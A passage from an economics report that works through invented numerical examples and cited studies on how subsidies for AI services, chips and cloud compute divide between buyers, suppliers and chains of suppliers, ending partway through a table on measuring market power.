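Suppose one company sells an AI service that costs it €20 a unit to provide. Demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the price buyers pay and Q is the number of units they buy. At a price of €60, the company sells 40 units and makes a profit of €1,600. Its profit would fall to €1,599 at either €59 or €61.

The government then introduces a subsidy for every buyer. The table shows the results of several versions of this subsidy, each starting from the €60 price.

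| Subsidy | List price | Buyer's price | Units sold | Government outlay | Rise in profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 per unit | €65 | €55 | 45 | €450 | €425 | €212.50 |
| €10 per unit, capacity fixed at 40 | €70 | €60 | 40 | €400 | €400 | €0 |
| Refund of one-sixth of the bill | €70 | €58.33 | 41.7 | €486 | €483 | €68 |
| Refund of half the bill | €110 | €55 | 45 | €2,475 | €2,450 | €212.50 |

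With a subsidy of €10 per unit, buyers will accept a list price €10 higher for any given quantity, so the company faces the demand curve P = 110 − Q. Its most profitable list price is €65, which leaves buyers paying €55. The company earns €5 more on each of the original 40 units and €45 on each of the five additional ones, which adds €425 to its profit. Buyers save €5 on each of the original 40 units and gain an average of €2.50 on each additional one, because those units are worth between €55 and €60 to them. Their total gain is €212.50, half the company's, which matches the formula when θ is 1 and ρ is 0.5.

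Together, the company and its buyers gain €637.50 from an outlay of €450. Without the subsidy, the monopoly price shuts out customers who value the service at nearly €60, even though it costs only €20 to provide. The five additional units are worth €57.50 each on average, so each creates €37.50 of value, and together they account for the €187.50 by which the gains exceed the outlay. In a competitive market, where the price already equals the cost of one more unit, the additional units would be worth less than they cost and the gains would fall short of the outlay. The net benefit to society is the €187.50 minus the cost of raising €450 in taxes.

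If the company has capacity for only 40 units, the subsidy cannot increase purchases. The company raises its list price by the full €10, buyers still pay €60 after the subsidy, and the company gains the entire €400 outlay. As with farmland, competition would not change this result, because buyers would still bid the list price up from €60 to €70 if 20 rival suppliers had 40 units between them. Suppliers' capture of the full subsidy is therefore not in itself evidence of market power.

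### Why a percentage refund can cost so much more

When the government refunds half the bill, the buyer's price again falls to €55, but the list price rises to €110. The government spends €2,475, more than five times what it paid to reach the same buyer's price with a per-unit subsidy. Buyers gain the same €212.50, and the additional €2,025 all goes to the company.

The refund makes customers respond less to a higher price, because a €2 increase now costs them only €1. Kiso (2022), in *A Subsidy That Is Inversely Related to the Product Price*, identifies this effect on the elasticity of the demand sellers face as a key reason the form of a subsidy matters when sellers have market power.

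The increase is this size because, with a 50% refund, the company receives €2 for every €1 that a buyer pays. The most profitable price for buyers to pay is therefore the one the company would choose if there were no refund and its costs halved, from €20 to €10 a unit. A €10 cut in costs lowers the buyer's price by €5, just as the €10 per-unit subsidy did.

The refund lowers the buyer's price less when the supplier's costs are a small part of that price. In *Pass-through, welfare, and incidence under imperfect competition*, Adachi and Fabinger (2022) derive a general relationship between percentage and per-unit taxes that also applies to small subsidies. For each euro of support at the original price, a percentage subsidy lowers the buyer's price by (1 − θ/εD) times as much as a per-unit subsidy. With no tax or subsidy already in place, that factor equals the cost of one more unit divided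 by the price, which is one-third in the example.

The factor is close to zero for a monopolist whose software costs almost nothing to provide to one more user. If the cost were exactly zero, the monopolist would respond to a 50% refund by doubling its list price, and its customers would pay the same as before. This holds for any demand curve, provided every customer gets the refund.

A 50% refund is also worth more initially than €10 per unit, because it saves the buyer €30 at the original price of €60. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Wey (2025), in *Comparing the Effects of Subsidies on Target Goods*, therefore compare subsidies by the cost of reaching a given level of sales and by how much sales grow when each subsidy offers the same saving at the original price. Under monopoly, the percentage subsidy does worse on both measures. In the example, a refund of one-sixth is worth €10 at the original price,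 but it lowers the buyer's price by only €1.67, compared with €5 under the per-unit subsidy.

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Wey find that, in a competitive market, percentage and fixed subsidies cost the same for a given level of sales. A percentage subsidy that offers the same initial saving as a fixed one raises the list price more, because the payment grows with the price, but it also increases sales more. They suggest this may help explain why heat pumps cost more in Germany, which pays a percentage of the price, than in France, which pays a fixed amount. However, the two countries may differ in many other ways.

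The 50% refund produces such an extreme result because there is one supplier, every buyer gets the refund and nothing caps it. Changing any of these assumptions makes a large difference:

- With four identical suppliers in Cournot's model, the list price starts at €36 and rises to €56, while the buyer's price falls from €36 to €28. The suppliers' profits rise by 78% of the outlay, compared with 99% for the monopolist. Four competitors are therefore not enough to make an uncapped percentage refund cheap.
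- With a cap of €10 on the refund for each unit, the monopolist gains nothing more from the refund by charging above €20. The subsidy then works like €10 per unit and costs €450 instead of €2,475.
- If only 1% of otherwise identical buyers get the refund and the monopolist must charge everyone the same price, the list price rises from €60 to about €60.25. Going any higher would lose too many of the customers who pay the full price.

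### A small programme in a large market

Many AI subsidies are small compared with the market their recipients buy in. Suppose competing cloud providers sell 100 million GPU-hours a year at €2 each, and everyone pays the same price. The government pays €0.10 an hour towards 1 million of those hours, or 1% of the total. The elasticity of demand is 1 for all buyers, and the elasticity of supply is 0.25.

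If the subsidy covered every hour, the list price would rise by 80% of the subsidy, or 8 cents. Because it covers only 1% of purchases, it adds about a hundredth as much demand, and the list price rises by 0.8% of the subsidy, or 0.08 cents. Recipients keep 99.2% of the payment, so judging by their invoices, the programme appears to lose almost nothing to higher prices.

The tiny price rise, however, applies to all 100 million hours, so providers gain €80,000 when the government spends €100,000. Recipients gain €99,200. The other buyers, who receive no subsidy, pay €79,200 more for their compute. The gains of the recipients and providers, minus the other buyers' loss, equal the €100,000 the government spent.

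Recipients can therefore keep nearly all of a subsidy while suppliers gain an amount equal to most of it. The pass-through rate on recipients' purchases shows whether the programme helped them, but doesn't measure what it cost everyone else. An evaluation based only on recipients' bills would miss that cost. Even with data on the whole market, a price change of 0.04% would be hard to detect, because GPU prices can move by several per cent in a month for other reasons.

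The effect on other buyers may be easier to detect in housing, where markets are local and a programme can cover a larger share of each one. *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing* compared American metropolitan areas that had more rent vouchers with those that had fewer, and estimated that vouchers had raised low-income rents by an average of 16% in the 90 largest. Poor households without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more in rent, while voucher holders received $5.8 billion in subsidies. On these figures, low-income households as a group lost $2.4 billion.

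That loss is larger than the simple calculation allows. If voucher holders and other tenants responded to prices in the same way, the other tenants could not lose more than the government spent. The vouchers may have increased recipients' demand for housing by more than an ordinary price cut would have, or the estimate may be too high because areas with more vouchers could have had rising rents for other reasons.

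*Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, which followed the same homes over time, found no effect on overall rents, but it found the largest increases in cities where housing supply was relatively inelastic, as the competitive rule predicts. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a subsidy can harm buyers who do not receive it, but the size of that harm is uncertain.

The small-programme result also depends on everyone paying the same price. If a provider had no close rivals and could set a separate price for voucher holders, it could charge them more without losing other business, and recipients would keep far less than 99% of the subsidy.

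## Following the gain through a chain of suppliers

The monopolist in the earlier example sold directly to the final buyer. A cloud provider has to buy chips before it can rent out compute, and the chip company may have market power too. If so, the cloud provider adds its own markup to a cost that already includes the chip company's. These successive markups affect how much of a subsidy reaches the final buyer and which supplier gains most.

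### A chip monopolist and a cloud monopolist

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one company makes AI chips at a cost of €20 a unit and sells them to the only cloud provider. The cloud provider has no other costs and needs one unit of chips for each unit of compute. Final demand is P = 100 − Q, as before. The chip company sets its price first, and then the cloud provider sets its price.

If the cloud provider pays w for each unit of chips, its profit is (100 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The chip company can predict this response, so it sets w at €60, which maximises its own profit of (w − 20)(100 − w)/2. The cloud provider then charges €80 and sells 20 units. The chip company makes €40 on each unit and the cloud provider makes €20.

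The government now pays final buyers €10 a unit. Buyers will accept a list price €10 higher for any given quantity, so 110 replaces 100 in both steps. The chip price rises to €65, the cloud provider's list price rises to €87.50, and sales grow to 22.5 units. After the subsidy, buyers pay €77.50, €2.50 less than before. The pass-through rate is 25%, half the rate with a single monopolist.

The chip company's profit rises by €212.50, the cloud provider's by €106.25, and buyers gain €53.13, a ratio of 4:2:1. Together, these gains exceed the €225 the government spends, as they do with a single monopolist.

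Of the €7.50 increase in the cloud provider's list price, €5 goes to the chip company. An analyst who saw only the cloud bills might conclude that the cloud provider had kept the whole increase, or three-quarters of the subsidy.

RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, explains why the chip company does better. With straight-line demand, the cloud provider passes on only half of an increase in the chip price. A chip company that charges €2 more therefore raises the final price by only €1, and loses fewer sales than if it sold to final buyers itself. This lets it set a markup twice as large as the cloud provider's. The overall pass-through rate is the product of the rates at the two stages, here a half times a half, or a quarter. A third monopolist in the chain would reduce it to an eighth.

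A different demand curve can reverse the effect of the extra stage. If the demand elasticity is 2 at every price, each monopolist charges twice its unit cost, so the chip price is €40 and the final price €80. A subsidy of €1 a unit then lowers the buyer's price by €4, compared with €2 with a single monopolist. *Double marginalization and cost pass-through* (Adachi and Ebina, 2014) shows that with two successive monopolists, the curvature of final demand determines how pass-through to the final price compares with pass-through to the wholesale price.

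### Changing one assumption at a time

The table gives the results for a subsidy of €10 a unit when one feature of the example changes. In every case, all buyers' purchases qualify for the subsidy.

| Case | Chip price | Buyer's price | Chip company's gain | Cloud provider's gain | Buyers' gain | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monopolists, buyer receives the subsidy | €60 → €65 | €80 → €77.50 | €212.50 | €106.25 | €53.13 | €225 |
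| Two monopolists, cloud provider receives it | €60 → €65 | €80 → €77.50 | €212.50 | €106.25 | €53.13 | €225 |
| Two monopolists, chip company receives it | €60 → €55 | €80 → €77.50 | €212.50 | €106.25 | €53.13 | €225 |
| Competitive cloud providers | €60 → €65 | €60 → €55 | €425 | €0 | €212.50 | €450 |
| Competitive chip companies | €20 → €20 | €60 → €55 | €0 | €425 | €212.50 | €450 |
| One integrated monopolist | No outside price | €60 → €55 | €425 for the combined firm | – | €212.50 | €450 |

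Competition among cloud providers removes their markup, so the final price starts at €60 instead of €80 and twice as many units qualify for the subsidy. For each euro the government spends, buyers gain 47 cents instead of 24, while the chip company gains 94 cents with or without this competition.

If the chip companies compete and the cloud provider is the monopolist, the cloud provider gains the €425. Buyers are equally well off either way, so an analyst cannot tell from their gain which supplier has the market power.

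A firm that both makes chips and rents out compute has no reason to charge itself a markup, so its customers gain as much from the subsidy as they would if independent cloud providers competed. The firm is still a monopolist, however, and gains twice as much as its customers do.

Paying the subsidy to the chip company instead of the buyer doesn't change who gains or by how much. The chip company cuts its price from €60 to €55 but also collects €10 from the government, so it takes in €65 a unit, the same as when the buyer receives the subsidy. In this example, who gains depends on where in the supply chain the market power lies. Real prices may not adjust so neatly. The economist Caroline Weber cites studies in which it did matter who paid a tax, because prices were slow to change or because evasion was easier at one stage of the supply chain than at another.

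A percentage subsidy is a partial exception. Suppose the government refunds one-sixth of either the buyers' cloud bills or the cloud provider's chip bills. Either refund reduces the buyer's price to €79.17 and raises the chip company's profit by about €242. But the cloud bill is larger than the chip bill, so refunding one-sixth of it costs the government about €330 instead of €243. The cloud provider gets all of the extra €87.

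A chip shortage can also outweigh the cloud provider's market power. If the chip company can make only 20 units, a subsidy of €10 a unit raises the chip price from €60 to €70 and the list price of compute from €80 to €90. Buyers still pay €80 after the subsidy. The chip company gains the full €200 outlay, and the cloud provider gains nothing even though it has no competitors.

### A few firms at each stage

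Most supply chains have several firms at each stage. Peitz and Reisinger (2009), in *Indirect Taxation in Vertical Oligopoly*, study taxes on such a chain, using Cournot's model at both stages. A subsidy works like a negative tax, so their formulas also apply here. With straight-line demand, constant unit costs, M identical chip companies and N identical cloud providers, the pass-through rate of a per-unit subsidy is

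ρ = M/(M + 1) × N/(N + 1).

With one firm at each stage, this gives the 25% in the example. With three chip companies and five cloud providers, it gives 62.5%. An analyst who assumed a fixed chip price would instead predict 83%.

Counting only the firms that sell to the subsidised customer can be badly misleading, and the mistake is larger when many cloud providers depend on very few chip companies. Ten cloud providers on their own would pass on 91% of a subsidy, but the rate falls to 45% if they all buy from a chip monopolist.

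Peitz and Reisinger also consider demand with an elasticity of 1, where buyers spend the same total amount whatever the price. With five cloud providers, a tax of €1 then raises the final price by €1.25 if the chip companies are perfectly competitive, and by about €1.88 if there are only three of them. A price rise larger than the tax is called "overshifting", and a smaller one "undershifting". Limited competition among chip companies thus magnifies overshifting on this demand curve and undershifting on a straight-line one.

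This happens because chip companies respond to changes in the cloud providers' margins. When a subsidy widens those margins, chip companies can raise their own price and take part of the increase. When final prices fall by more than the subsidy, the cloud providers' margins shrink, and so do the chip companies'. Peitz and Reisinger establish this magnification for two common families of demand curves. With other curves, concentration among chip companies could turn undershifting into overshifting or the reverse.

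These results hold the number of firms constant. In the long run, a subsidy draws new firms into both stages, which strengthens competition and lowers prices further. A tax has the opposite effect. Suppose demand is a straight line, the market starts with three chip companies and five cloud providers, and firms enter until their profits only just cover their fixed costs. The pass-through rate in the model is then about 103%, compared with 62.5% without entry. Buyers gain slightly more than the whole subsidy because new chip companies push down the price of chips. That much entry is unlikely within a two-year programme, so 62.5% is probably the better guide for one.

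### Contracts, bargaining and fixed fees

In the example, the chip company sets a price per unit and the cloud provider accepts it, but large companies often negotiate more complicated terms. The next table compares several arrangements between the same two monopolists, again with a subsidy of €10 a unit for final buyers. Each row shows how the subsidy changes the outcome under that arrangement.

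| Arrangement | Fall in buyer's price | Chip company's gain | Cloud provider's gain | Buyers' gain | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company sets its price freely | €2.50 | €212.50 | €106.25 | €53.13 | €225 |
| Contract holds the chip price at €60 | €5 | €200 | €225 | €112.50 | €250 |
| Contract holds the price at €60 and the quantity at 20 | €0 | €0 | €200 | €0 | €200 |
| Firms bargain over the chip price as equals | €3.75 | €159.38 | €239.06 | €119.53 | €337.50 |
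| Chips sold at cost, plus an unchanged fixed fee | €5 | €0 | €425 | €212.50 | €450 |

A long-term contract that holds the chip price at €60 doubles buyers' savings per unit. The chip company still gains €200, because it sells five more units and makes €40 on each. If the contract also limits the quantity, the cloud provider has no extra compute to sell, so it raises its list price by the full subsidy. The cloud provider, rather than the chip company, keeps the subsidy money until the contract ends.

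Bargaining power can move the gain in the same direction. In the fourth row, which uses the standard Nash bargaining model, the two firms are equally strong and have no other trading partners. They agree on a chip price of €40 before the subsidy and €42.50 after it, so the chip company takes only a quarter of each €10 through a higher price. Gaudin, in *Pass-through, vertical contracts, and bargains*, identifies bargaining power and the type of contract as major determinants of pass-through. But Adachi finds that when demand is very convex (strongly curved), the retailer passes on nearly all of a change in the wholesale price, however the firms divide bargaining power.

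A supplier can avoid successive markups by selling each unit at cost and taking its profit as a fixed fee, as RBB Economics explains. In the example, the chip company could charge €20 a unit plus a fee of €1,000. The cloud provider would then choose the same price as an integrated firm, and both companies would earn more than they do with separate markups.

Under this arrangement, the cloud provider initially keeps the whole €425 rise in profit. When the contract comes up for renewal, the chip company can ask for a higher fee. With enough bargaining power, it could take most of that profit without any change in the chip price or the cloud price. An analyst who checked only unit prices would miss this transfer, so it helps to check minimum payments, rebates and other contract terms too.

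### Evidence from cigarettes and fuel

Economists have not measured how a subsidy for AI buyers divides between chip companies and cloud providers. The closest evidence comes mainly from studies of taxes on other goods.

*Tax Incidence in a Vertical Supply Chain* (Rozema, 2018) measures the split between stages most directly. It combines monthly wholesale prices for individual cigarette brands with retail prices from Nielsen's data on household purchases. It finds that each dollar of tax raised wholesale prices by 80 cents and retail prices by 72 cents. Manufacturers therefore absorbed about 20 cents of each dollar, and firms further down the chain absorbed about 8. The downstream firms' share was 29% of the total absorbed by firms, consistent with Rozema's conclusion that it was no more than a third.

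If subsidies worked the same way, manufacturers would keep more than twice as much as the firms that sell their products. In the chip-and-cloud example, the company at the top of the chain also takes twice as much through higher prices as the one below it. But those two companies together keep 75% of the subsidy, compared with 28% for cigarettes, so Rozema's results do not confirm the model. The results also depend on manufacturers' list prices, which may leave out private discounts. A similar study of AI would need data on what cloud providers pay for chips, and they often negotiate those prices in private.

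Refiners run some petrol stations and independent firms run others, so comparing the two can test how vertical integration affects tax pass-through. In *The Heterogeneous Tax Pass-Through Under Different Vertical Relationships*, Bajo Buenestado and Borrella-Mas matched a major Spanish refiner's confidential contracts with stations to pump prices. They found that pass-through of a fuel tax was about 38% higher at vertically integrated stations than at independent ones. If independent stations passed on 60% of a tax, for example, integrated ones would pass on about 83%.

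The direction of the effect fits the theory of successive markups. The effect is smaller than in the example, where integration doubles the pass-through rate, but that is plausible in a market with several refiners and many stations. Integration may not be the only cause. Stolper's *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes* compared Spanish diesel prices before and after tax increases and also found higher pass-through at stations carrying the brands of integrated refiners. But it found higher pass-through where local competition was weaker as well, so market power could explain part of the difference between stations.

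Spain later subsidised fuel in the same market, giving drivers 20 cents off each litre from April 2022. In *Heterogeneous and dynamic pass-through of a fuel subsidy to consumers*, Hidalgo-Pérez, Collado and Martínez-Jorge used daily prices from more than 11,000 stations to look for a jump when the discount began, after allowing for international fuel prices and exchange rates. Independent stations raised their diesel price by about 4.4 cents, or 22% of the subsidy, and their petrol price by 1.7 cents. Stations run by refiners passed on almost the whole discount for both fuels.

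This looks like the tax result in reverse, but the scheme treated stations differently. The large refiners had to fund 5 of the 20 cents themselves. Independent stations had to give drivers the discount and claim the money back later, and Hidalgo-Pérez and colleagues suggest that some raised prices because they were short of cash. If so, part of the difference came from the payment rules, and paying stations faster might have reduced it.

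The difference between the types of station faded after 43 days for diesel and 36 for petrol. Drivers may not have received the full subsidy even then, because refiners' stations could have raised their prices to match. Hidalgo-Pérez and colleagues cite another study that compared Spain with other EU countries and found that the discount raised diesel prices by about 5 cents on average, with little change during the scheme.

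Evidence from Colombia suggests the opposite. *Carbon tax pass-through* (Blundell and Vélez-Velásquez, 2024) uses monthly prices from petrol stations between 2018 and 2022. Colombia taxes the petrol in each gallon but not the ethanol mixed with it, so the effective tax varied between stations and over time. On average, prices rose by nearly 8 pesos for each peso of tax, but at vertically integrated stations the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The average estimate is so large that it may partly reflect other changes in prices.

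In Colombia, integrated stations with three or fewer nearby rivals passed on more of the tax than other stations with equally few rivals, as in Spain. The near-zero result came from integrated stations with more rivals. Blundell and Vélez-Velásquez note that, in theory, integration can raise or lower pass-through, depending partly on whether the integrated firm can cut off supplies to its rivals. An AI company that makes its own chips and rents out compute would avoid one markup, but its customers would not necessarily keep more of a subsidy.

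## How AI model suppliers may respond to a subsidy

The calculations so far assume that suppliers respond to a subsidy only by changing a price. A company that supplies AI models can also charge separate fees for adapting a model and running it, and it can decide how much technical information to publish, which affects how easily customers can move to a rival. Economists have begun to model these responses, but their results are predictions based on stated assumptions, not measurements of what happened after a real subsidy.

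### A subsidy for fine-tuning

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models one AI provider that serves two competing firms, such as two companies that sell AI assistants to lawyers. Each firm pays the provider to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the firm's own data. It pays again for inference, the running of the finished model, each time a customer uses the product. Events follow this order:

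1. The provider sets a fee for each unit of fine-tuning data and another for each use of the model.
2. Each firm decides how much data to prepare. More data makes its product better.
3. The firms see each other's quality and set their own prices.
4. Customers decide how much to buy from each firm.

The provider's compute cost and the firms' data-preparation cost both rise with the square of the amount of data. The government pays a share of the provider's compute cost for fine-tuning but nothing for inference.

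The subsidy leads the provider to cut its fine-tuning fee. The two firms that buy from it then use more data, so their products improve and customers gain, although the firms themselves may lose. The provider's profit always rises, because its costs fall and better products bring in more inference fees.

The table uses invented numbers in the paper's equations. The government pays half the compute cost in both cases, and the cases differ only in how expensive compute is. Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond the price they pay.

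| | Cheap compute | Expensive compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning fee per unit of data | 0.63 → 0.26 | 2.36 → 1.89 |
| Inference fee per use | 5.14 → 5.16 | 5.04 → 5.07 |
| Data used by each firm | 4.15 → 4.76 | 1.25 → 2.04 |
| Profit of each firm | 5.11 → 5.64 | 4.67 → 4.45 |
| Provider's profit | 60.06 → 64.00 | 41.39 → 46.50 |
| Consumer surplus | 36.07 → 40.97 | 17.13 → 21.62 |
| Government outlay | 4.53 | 8.35 |

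*Both competition parameters equal 1, the model's base quality is 9 and the data-preparation coefficient is 0.6. The compute coefficient is 0.2 in the first case and 2 in the second.*

When compute is expensive, each firm earns about 2.24 more from its sales after paying for inference. But it spends 1.57 more on preparing data and 0.90 more on fine-tuning, because it buys much more fine-tuning at the lower fee. Each firm improves its product partly to keep up with the other, and much of this effort cancels out. Anyone who looked only at the fine-tuning fee, which fell by a fifth, would wrongly conclude that the firms had gained.

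The paper calls a subsidy cost-effective if consumer surplus rises by more than the government spends. Its Proposition 2 shows that this is possible only when costs are low enough, as measured by the compute coefficient plus twice the data-preparation coefficient. With the other numbers in the example, this sum must be below about 1.87. In the low-cost case it is 1.4, and consumer surplus rises by 4.90 while the government spends 4.53. In the high-cost case it is 3.2, so a subsidy cannot be cost-effective. Some of the paper's later policy advice contradicts this proposition by recommending subsidies where costs are high.

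The subsidy rate also matters. In the cheap case, consumers gain 0.28 more than the outlay at a 25% rate, 0.37 more at 50% and only 0.17 more at 75%. At a higher rate, the subsidy pays a larger share of a compute bill that is also growing quickly.

This test of cost-effectiveness is narrow because it ignores profits. In the expensive case, the provider gains more (5.11) than consumers do (4.49). The subsidy fails the test even though net private gains are 9.15, more than the outlay of 8.35. Whether the subsidy is worthwhile depends on the cost of raising the taxes to fund it and on how much the government values profits at a company that may be foreign.

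The model has a single provider, so neither firm can take its data to another provider. It also assumes that the subsidy does not change the cost of compute, although a large programme could raise chip prices. The subsidy in the model lowers the provider's costs, whereas the Chinese city schemes that the paper cites as examples support firms that rent compute. If a government instead refunded a share of the firms' fine-tuning bills, the provider could collect more subsidy by raising its fee, so the model's results would not directly apply.

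According to the paper, compute should become cheaper over time, which would make subsidies more likely to pass its test. The rises in GPU rental prices during 2026 are evidence against this, at least for providers that rent their machines.

### A subsidy for using a model

Xu and colleagues study a subsidy paid to the buyer in a market that a competitor can enter later. An established developer, the incumbent, supplies a model to a "deployer", a company that builds an application on it. The deployer cares about both fees and openness, which here means anything a developer publishes that makes its model easier to adapt, such as documentation, software tools or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

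In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or a low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be. The deployer then adapts the model, and people use the application. In the second period, a rival developer offers its own model at the low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two.

Two things affect that choice. Experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper for the deployer to adapt the same model again, which favours staying. The incumbent's published tools and information make it cheaper to adapt the rival's model, which favours leaving. If both developers charge the low fee in the second period, the deployer stays when

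k × Q ≥ η,

where Q is how much people used the application in the first period, η (eta) is the incumbent's openness in that period, and k measures how much the deployer learns from each unit of use. A larger k means stronger lock-in.

The incumbent has three sensible strategies. The ranges of k in the table come from applying the paper's formulas to its main subsidy example, where the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.8 and the subsidy is 0.5 per unit of use in both periods.

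| Strategy | First-period fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice | Range of k without subsidy | Range of k with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | Leaves for the rival | Up to 0.050 | Up to 0.066 |
| Defend | High | Restricted | Stays | 0.050 to 0.180 | 0.066 to 0.187 |
| Dominate | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays | Above 0.180 | Above 0.187 |

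A supplier may respond to a subsidy by harvesting, defending or dominating. A supplier that harvests earns as much as it can now and gives up the customer later. One that defends keeps the customer by publishing less that could help a rival. One that dominates gives up revenue at first so that heavy use builds enough experience to keep the customer. The discounts in the UK's technology accelerator have a similar commercial logic.

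The subsidy increases use under all three strategies, but it makes the high-fee ones more attractive because each extra unit of use earns 2.5 in the first period instead of 0.8. This changes the incumbent's strategy in two ranges of k. The next table shows the results at one point in each range.

| | k = 0.06 | k = 0.185 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Defend → Harvest | Dominate → Defend |
| First-period fee | 2.5 → 2.5 | 0.8 → 2.5 |
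| Deployer's payment after subsidy | 2.5 → 2.0 | 0.8 → 2.0 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 0.08 → 1.50 | 0.64 → 0.38 |
| Incumbent's profit | 7.9 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 11.7 |
| Rival's profit | 0 → 11.8 | 0 → 0 |
| Deployer's profit | 13.6 → 40.1 | 25.2 → 22.2 |
| Consumer surplus | 17.0 → 114.9 | 42.8 → 35.2 |
| Government outlay | 9.2 | 5.1 |

In the right-hand column, the incumbent raises its fee by 1.7 in response to a subsidy of 0.5, so the deployer pays two and a half times as much as before. The incumbent also becomes less open, which makes its model harder to adapt. Use in the first period falls by about 40%. In the second period the deployer pays only 0.3 net of the subsidy, but use is still lower than it would have been without it because the deployer has built up less experience. The incumbent gains 2.1, the deployer and consumers together lose 10.6, and the government spends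 a further 5.1.

Every private party gains in the left-hand column. The large gains come mostly from the incumbent's switch to full openness, which makes both developers' models much cheaper to adapt. The subsidy only triggers that switch, so the ratio of gains to subsidy spending can't be used to predict what an ordinary subsidy would achieve.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Both switches happen where the incumbent would earn almost the same from either of two strategies. At k = 0.185, it would earn 11.64 from the subsidised market by keeping the low fee and 11.70 by switching to the high one. The harmful range covers about 3% of the values of k that the model allows in this example, and the helpful range about 6%. Nobody has measured k for real applications, so these shares don't show how likely either outcome is.

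Everywhere else, the fee stays the same and the deployer keeps the full subsidy on each unit. This happens because the incumbent can choose between only two fees, so it cannot raise its price a little. If an incumbent following Harvest could choose any fee, it would raise the fee from 2.5 to 2.75 and keep half of the subsidy, like the monopolist with straight-line demand in the earlier example.

The harmful result also disappears if the first-period fee can take any value and the rest of the model stays the same. At k = 0.185, the incumbent would charge 1.57 without the subsidy and 1.62 with it. The deployer's payment would fall from 1.57 to 1.12, and the incumbent would become slightly more open. The helpful switch at k = 0.06 still occurs. The fee rises by almost the whole subsidy there, but the deployer still gains from full openness. Xu and colleagues leave continuous fees for future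 research, so these figures are an illustrative extension of their example.

Real suppliers sometimes change prices in large steps, for instance by ending an introductory offer or moving customers to a different plan. The harmful case is therefore most relevant where a supplier offers a deep discount to win customers it expects to keep.

The result also holds only if most of the deployer's experience is useless with another model. The paper tests this assumption for an openness mandate, in an example with a low fee of 0.5. Dominate disappears once the learning coefficient for the rival's model exceeds about 0.018, while the coefficient for the incumbent's own model can be as high as 0.27. The harmful switch starts from Dominate, so even a little transferable experience would probably rule it out under a subsidy too. Rules that make it easier to change suppliers could have the same effect.

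Some evidence suggests that switching models takes work. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 100 chief information officers reported that investment in prompts, safeguards and automated workflows can make changing models more costly. They also cite a project that fine-tuned a model to choose headlines. Each two-hour run cost about $3 in GPU time, but the project took a lot of engineering effort. Neither source shows how much of that work a firm would have to repeat with a different model. Xu and colleagues propose measuring this by randomly giving software teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing the teams' costs of adapting that model and a rival supplier's model to new tasks.

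Competition matters just as much. The incumbent can more than triple its fee only because it has no rival in the first period. If the deployer could already buy a similar AI model for 0.8, it would have little reason to pay 2.5. The economic model also leaves out deployers that pay the developer no fee because they download an open AI model and run it themselves.

A subsidy could also attract new rivals. If openness stayed the same, the subsidy in the example would add about 12% to the revenue a rival could expect from winning the deployer. The effect on entry is an inference, because the paper studies rivals' entry decisions only under an openness mandate.

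### When the supplier is abroad

Many countries that subsidise AI adoption will help pay for foreign companies' products. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. The paper does not analyse subsidies for buying AI, but its model shows where the money might go.

The economy has two sectors. In one, firms can use AI to replace all their unskilled workers but still need some skilled ones. The other sector does not use AI and has to absorb the workers who lose their jobs. The monopolist can charge each firm a fixed access fee and a fee for each unit it produces with AI.

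The monopolist typically sets its fees as high as it can without making firms give up AI. If m is what a unit would cost to produce without AI, the highest usage fee is

m × [F/(F + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − skilled labour cost per unit,

where F is a firm's other fixed cost, φ (phi) is the access fee and σ (sigma) measures how readily consumers switch between firms' products. Suppose a unit costs €10 to produce without AI and needs €4 of skilled labour with it. With no access fee, the monopolist can charge up to €6 per unit.

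This formula also shows why capping one fee may achieve little. Suppose σ is 2, each firm has other fixed costs of €90,000, and a regulator caps the usage fee at €5. The monopolist could then add an access fee of up to €10,000 per firm, and firms would still use AI. Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a government would need to regulate both fees.

If the government paid €1 towards each unit of AI use, the monopolist could raise its usage fee from €6 to €7. If the government refunded half the usage fee, the monopolist could charge €12. In both cases firms would still pay €6 after the subsidy, so AI would be no less attractive to them, and the government's whole contribution would go to the monopolist abroad. This is an inference from the model, and it assumes that wages stay constant.

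Actual losses could be much smaller than in the model, where all firms are identical and the monopolist therefore knows exactly how much it can charge before they stop using AI. Real firms differ, and several suppliers may compete for them. A small country's subsidy is also unlikely to change a worldwide list price, although payments abroad would still rise if its firms bought more AI.

The effect on wages depends on whether the subsidy changes firms' use of AI. In the model, unskilled workers who lose their jobs to AI move into the other sector, where the extra competition for work lowers their pay. If the supplier then raises the price of AI, their old jobs do not return as long as firms still find AI worth using. The higher price makes the AI-using sector's products more expensive and reduces their variety, so real wages usually fall for both skilled and unskilled workers, including those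 already displaced.

By extension, a subsidy that the monopolist captures in full would leave firms' costs and workers' wages unchanged, but households would pay the tax that funded it. A subsidy that led more firms to adopt AI could also displace more workers. Suppose the monopolist's cost is €6.50 per unit. No firm in the example would pay that much without help, but a €1 subsidy would make the sale possible. The country would then pay to replace workers with a technology that costs more than it saves.

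Domestic ownership changes the result, because profits that stay in the country add to national income. This partly supports Canada's higher subsidy rate for Canadian-owned cloud providers, as long as their foreign chip suppliers do not capture the gain.

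## Measuring market power and scarcity in the AI supply chain

The calculations so far have used invented elasticities and markups. Company accounts, price indices and usage data can replace some of them with real figures. However, none of this evidence directly measures how prices respond to an AI subsidy, so any pass-through rate based on it is still an inference.

### What each kind of evidence can show

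The table matches the available evidence to the terms in the single-market formulas. The conduct parameter, θ, measures how far above cost suppliers set their price.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares | θ | The figures may cover too wide or too narrow a market |
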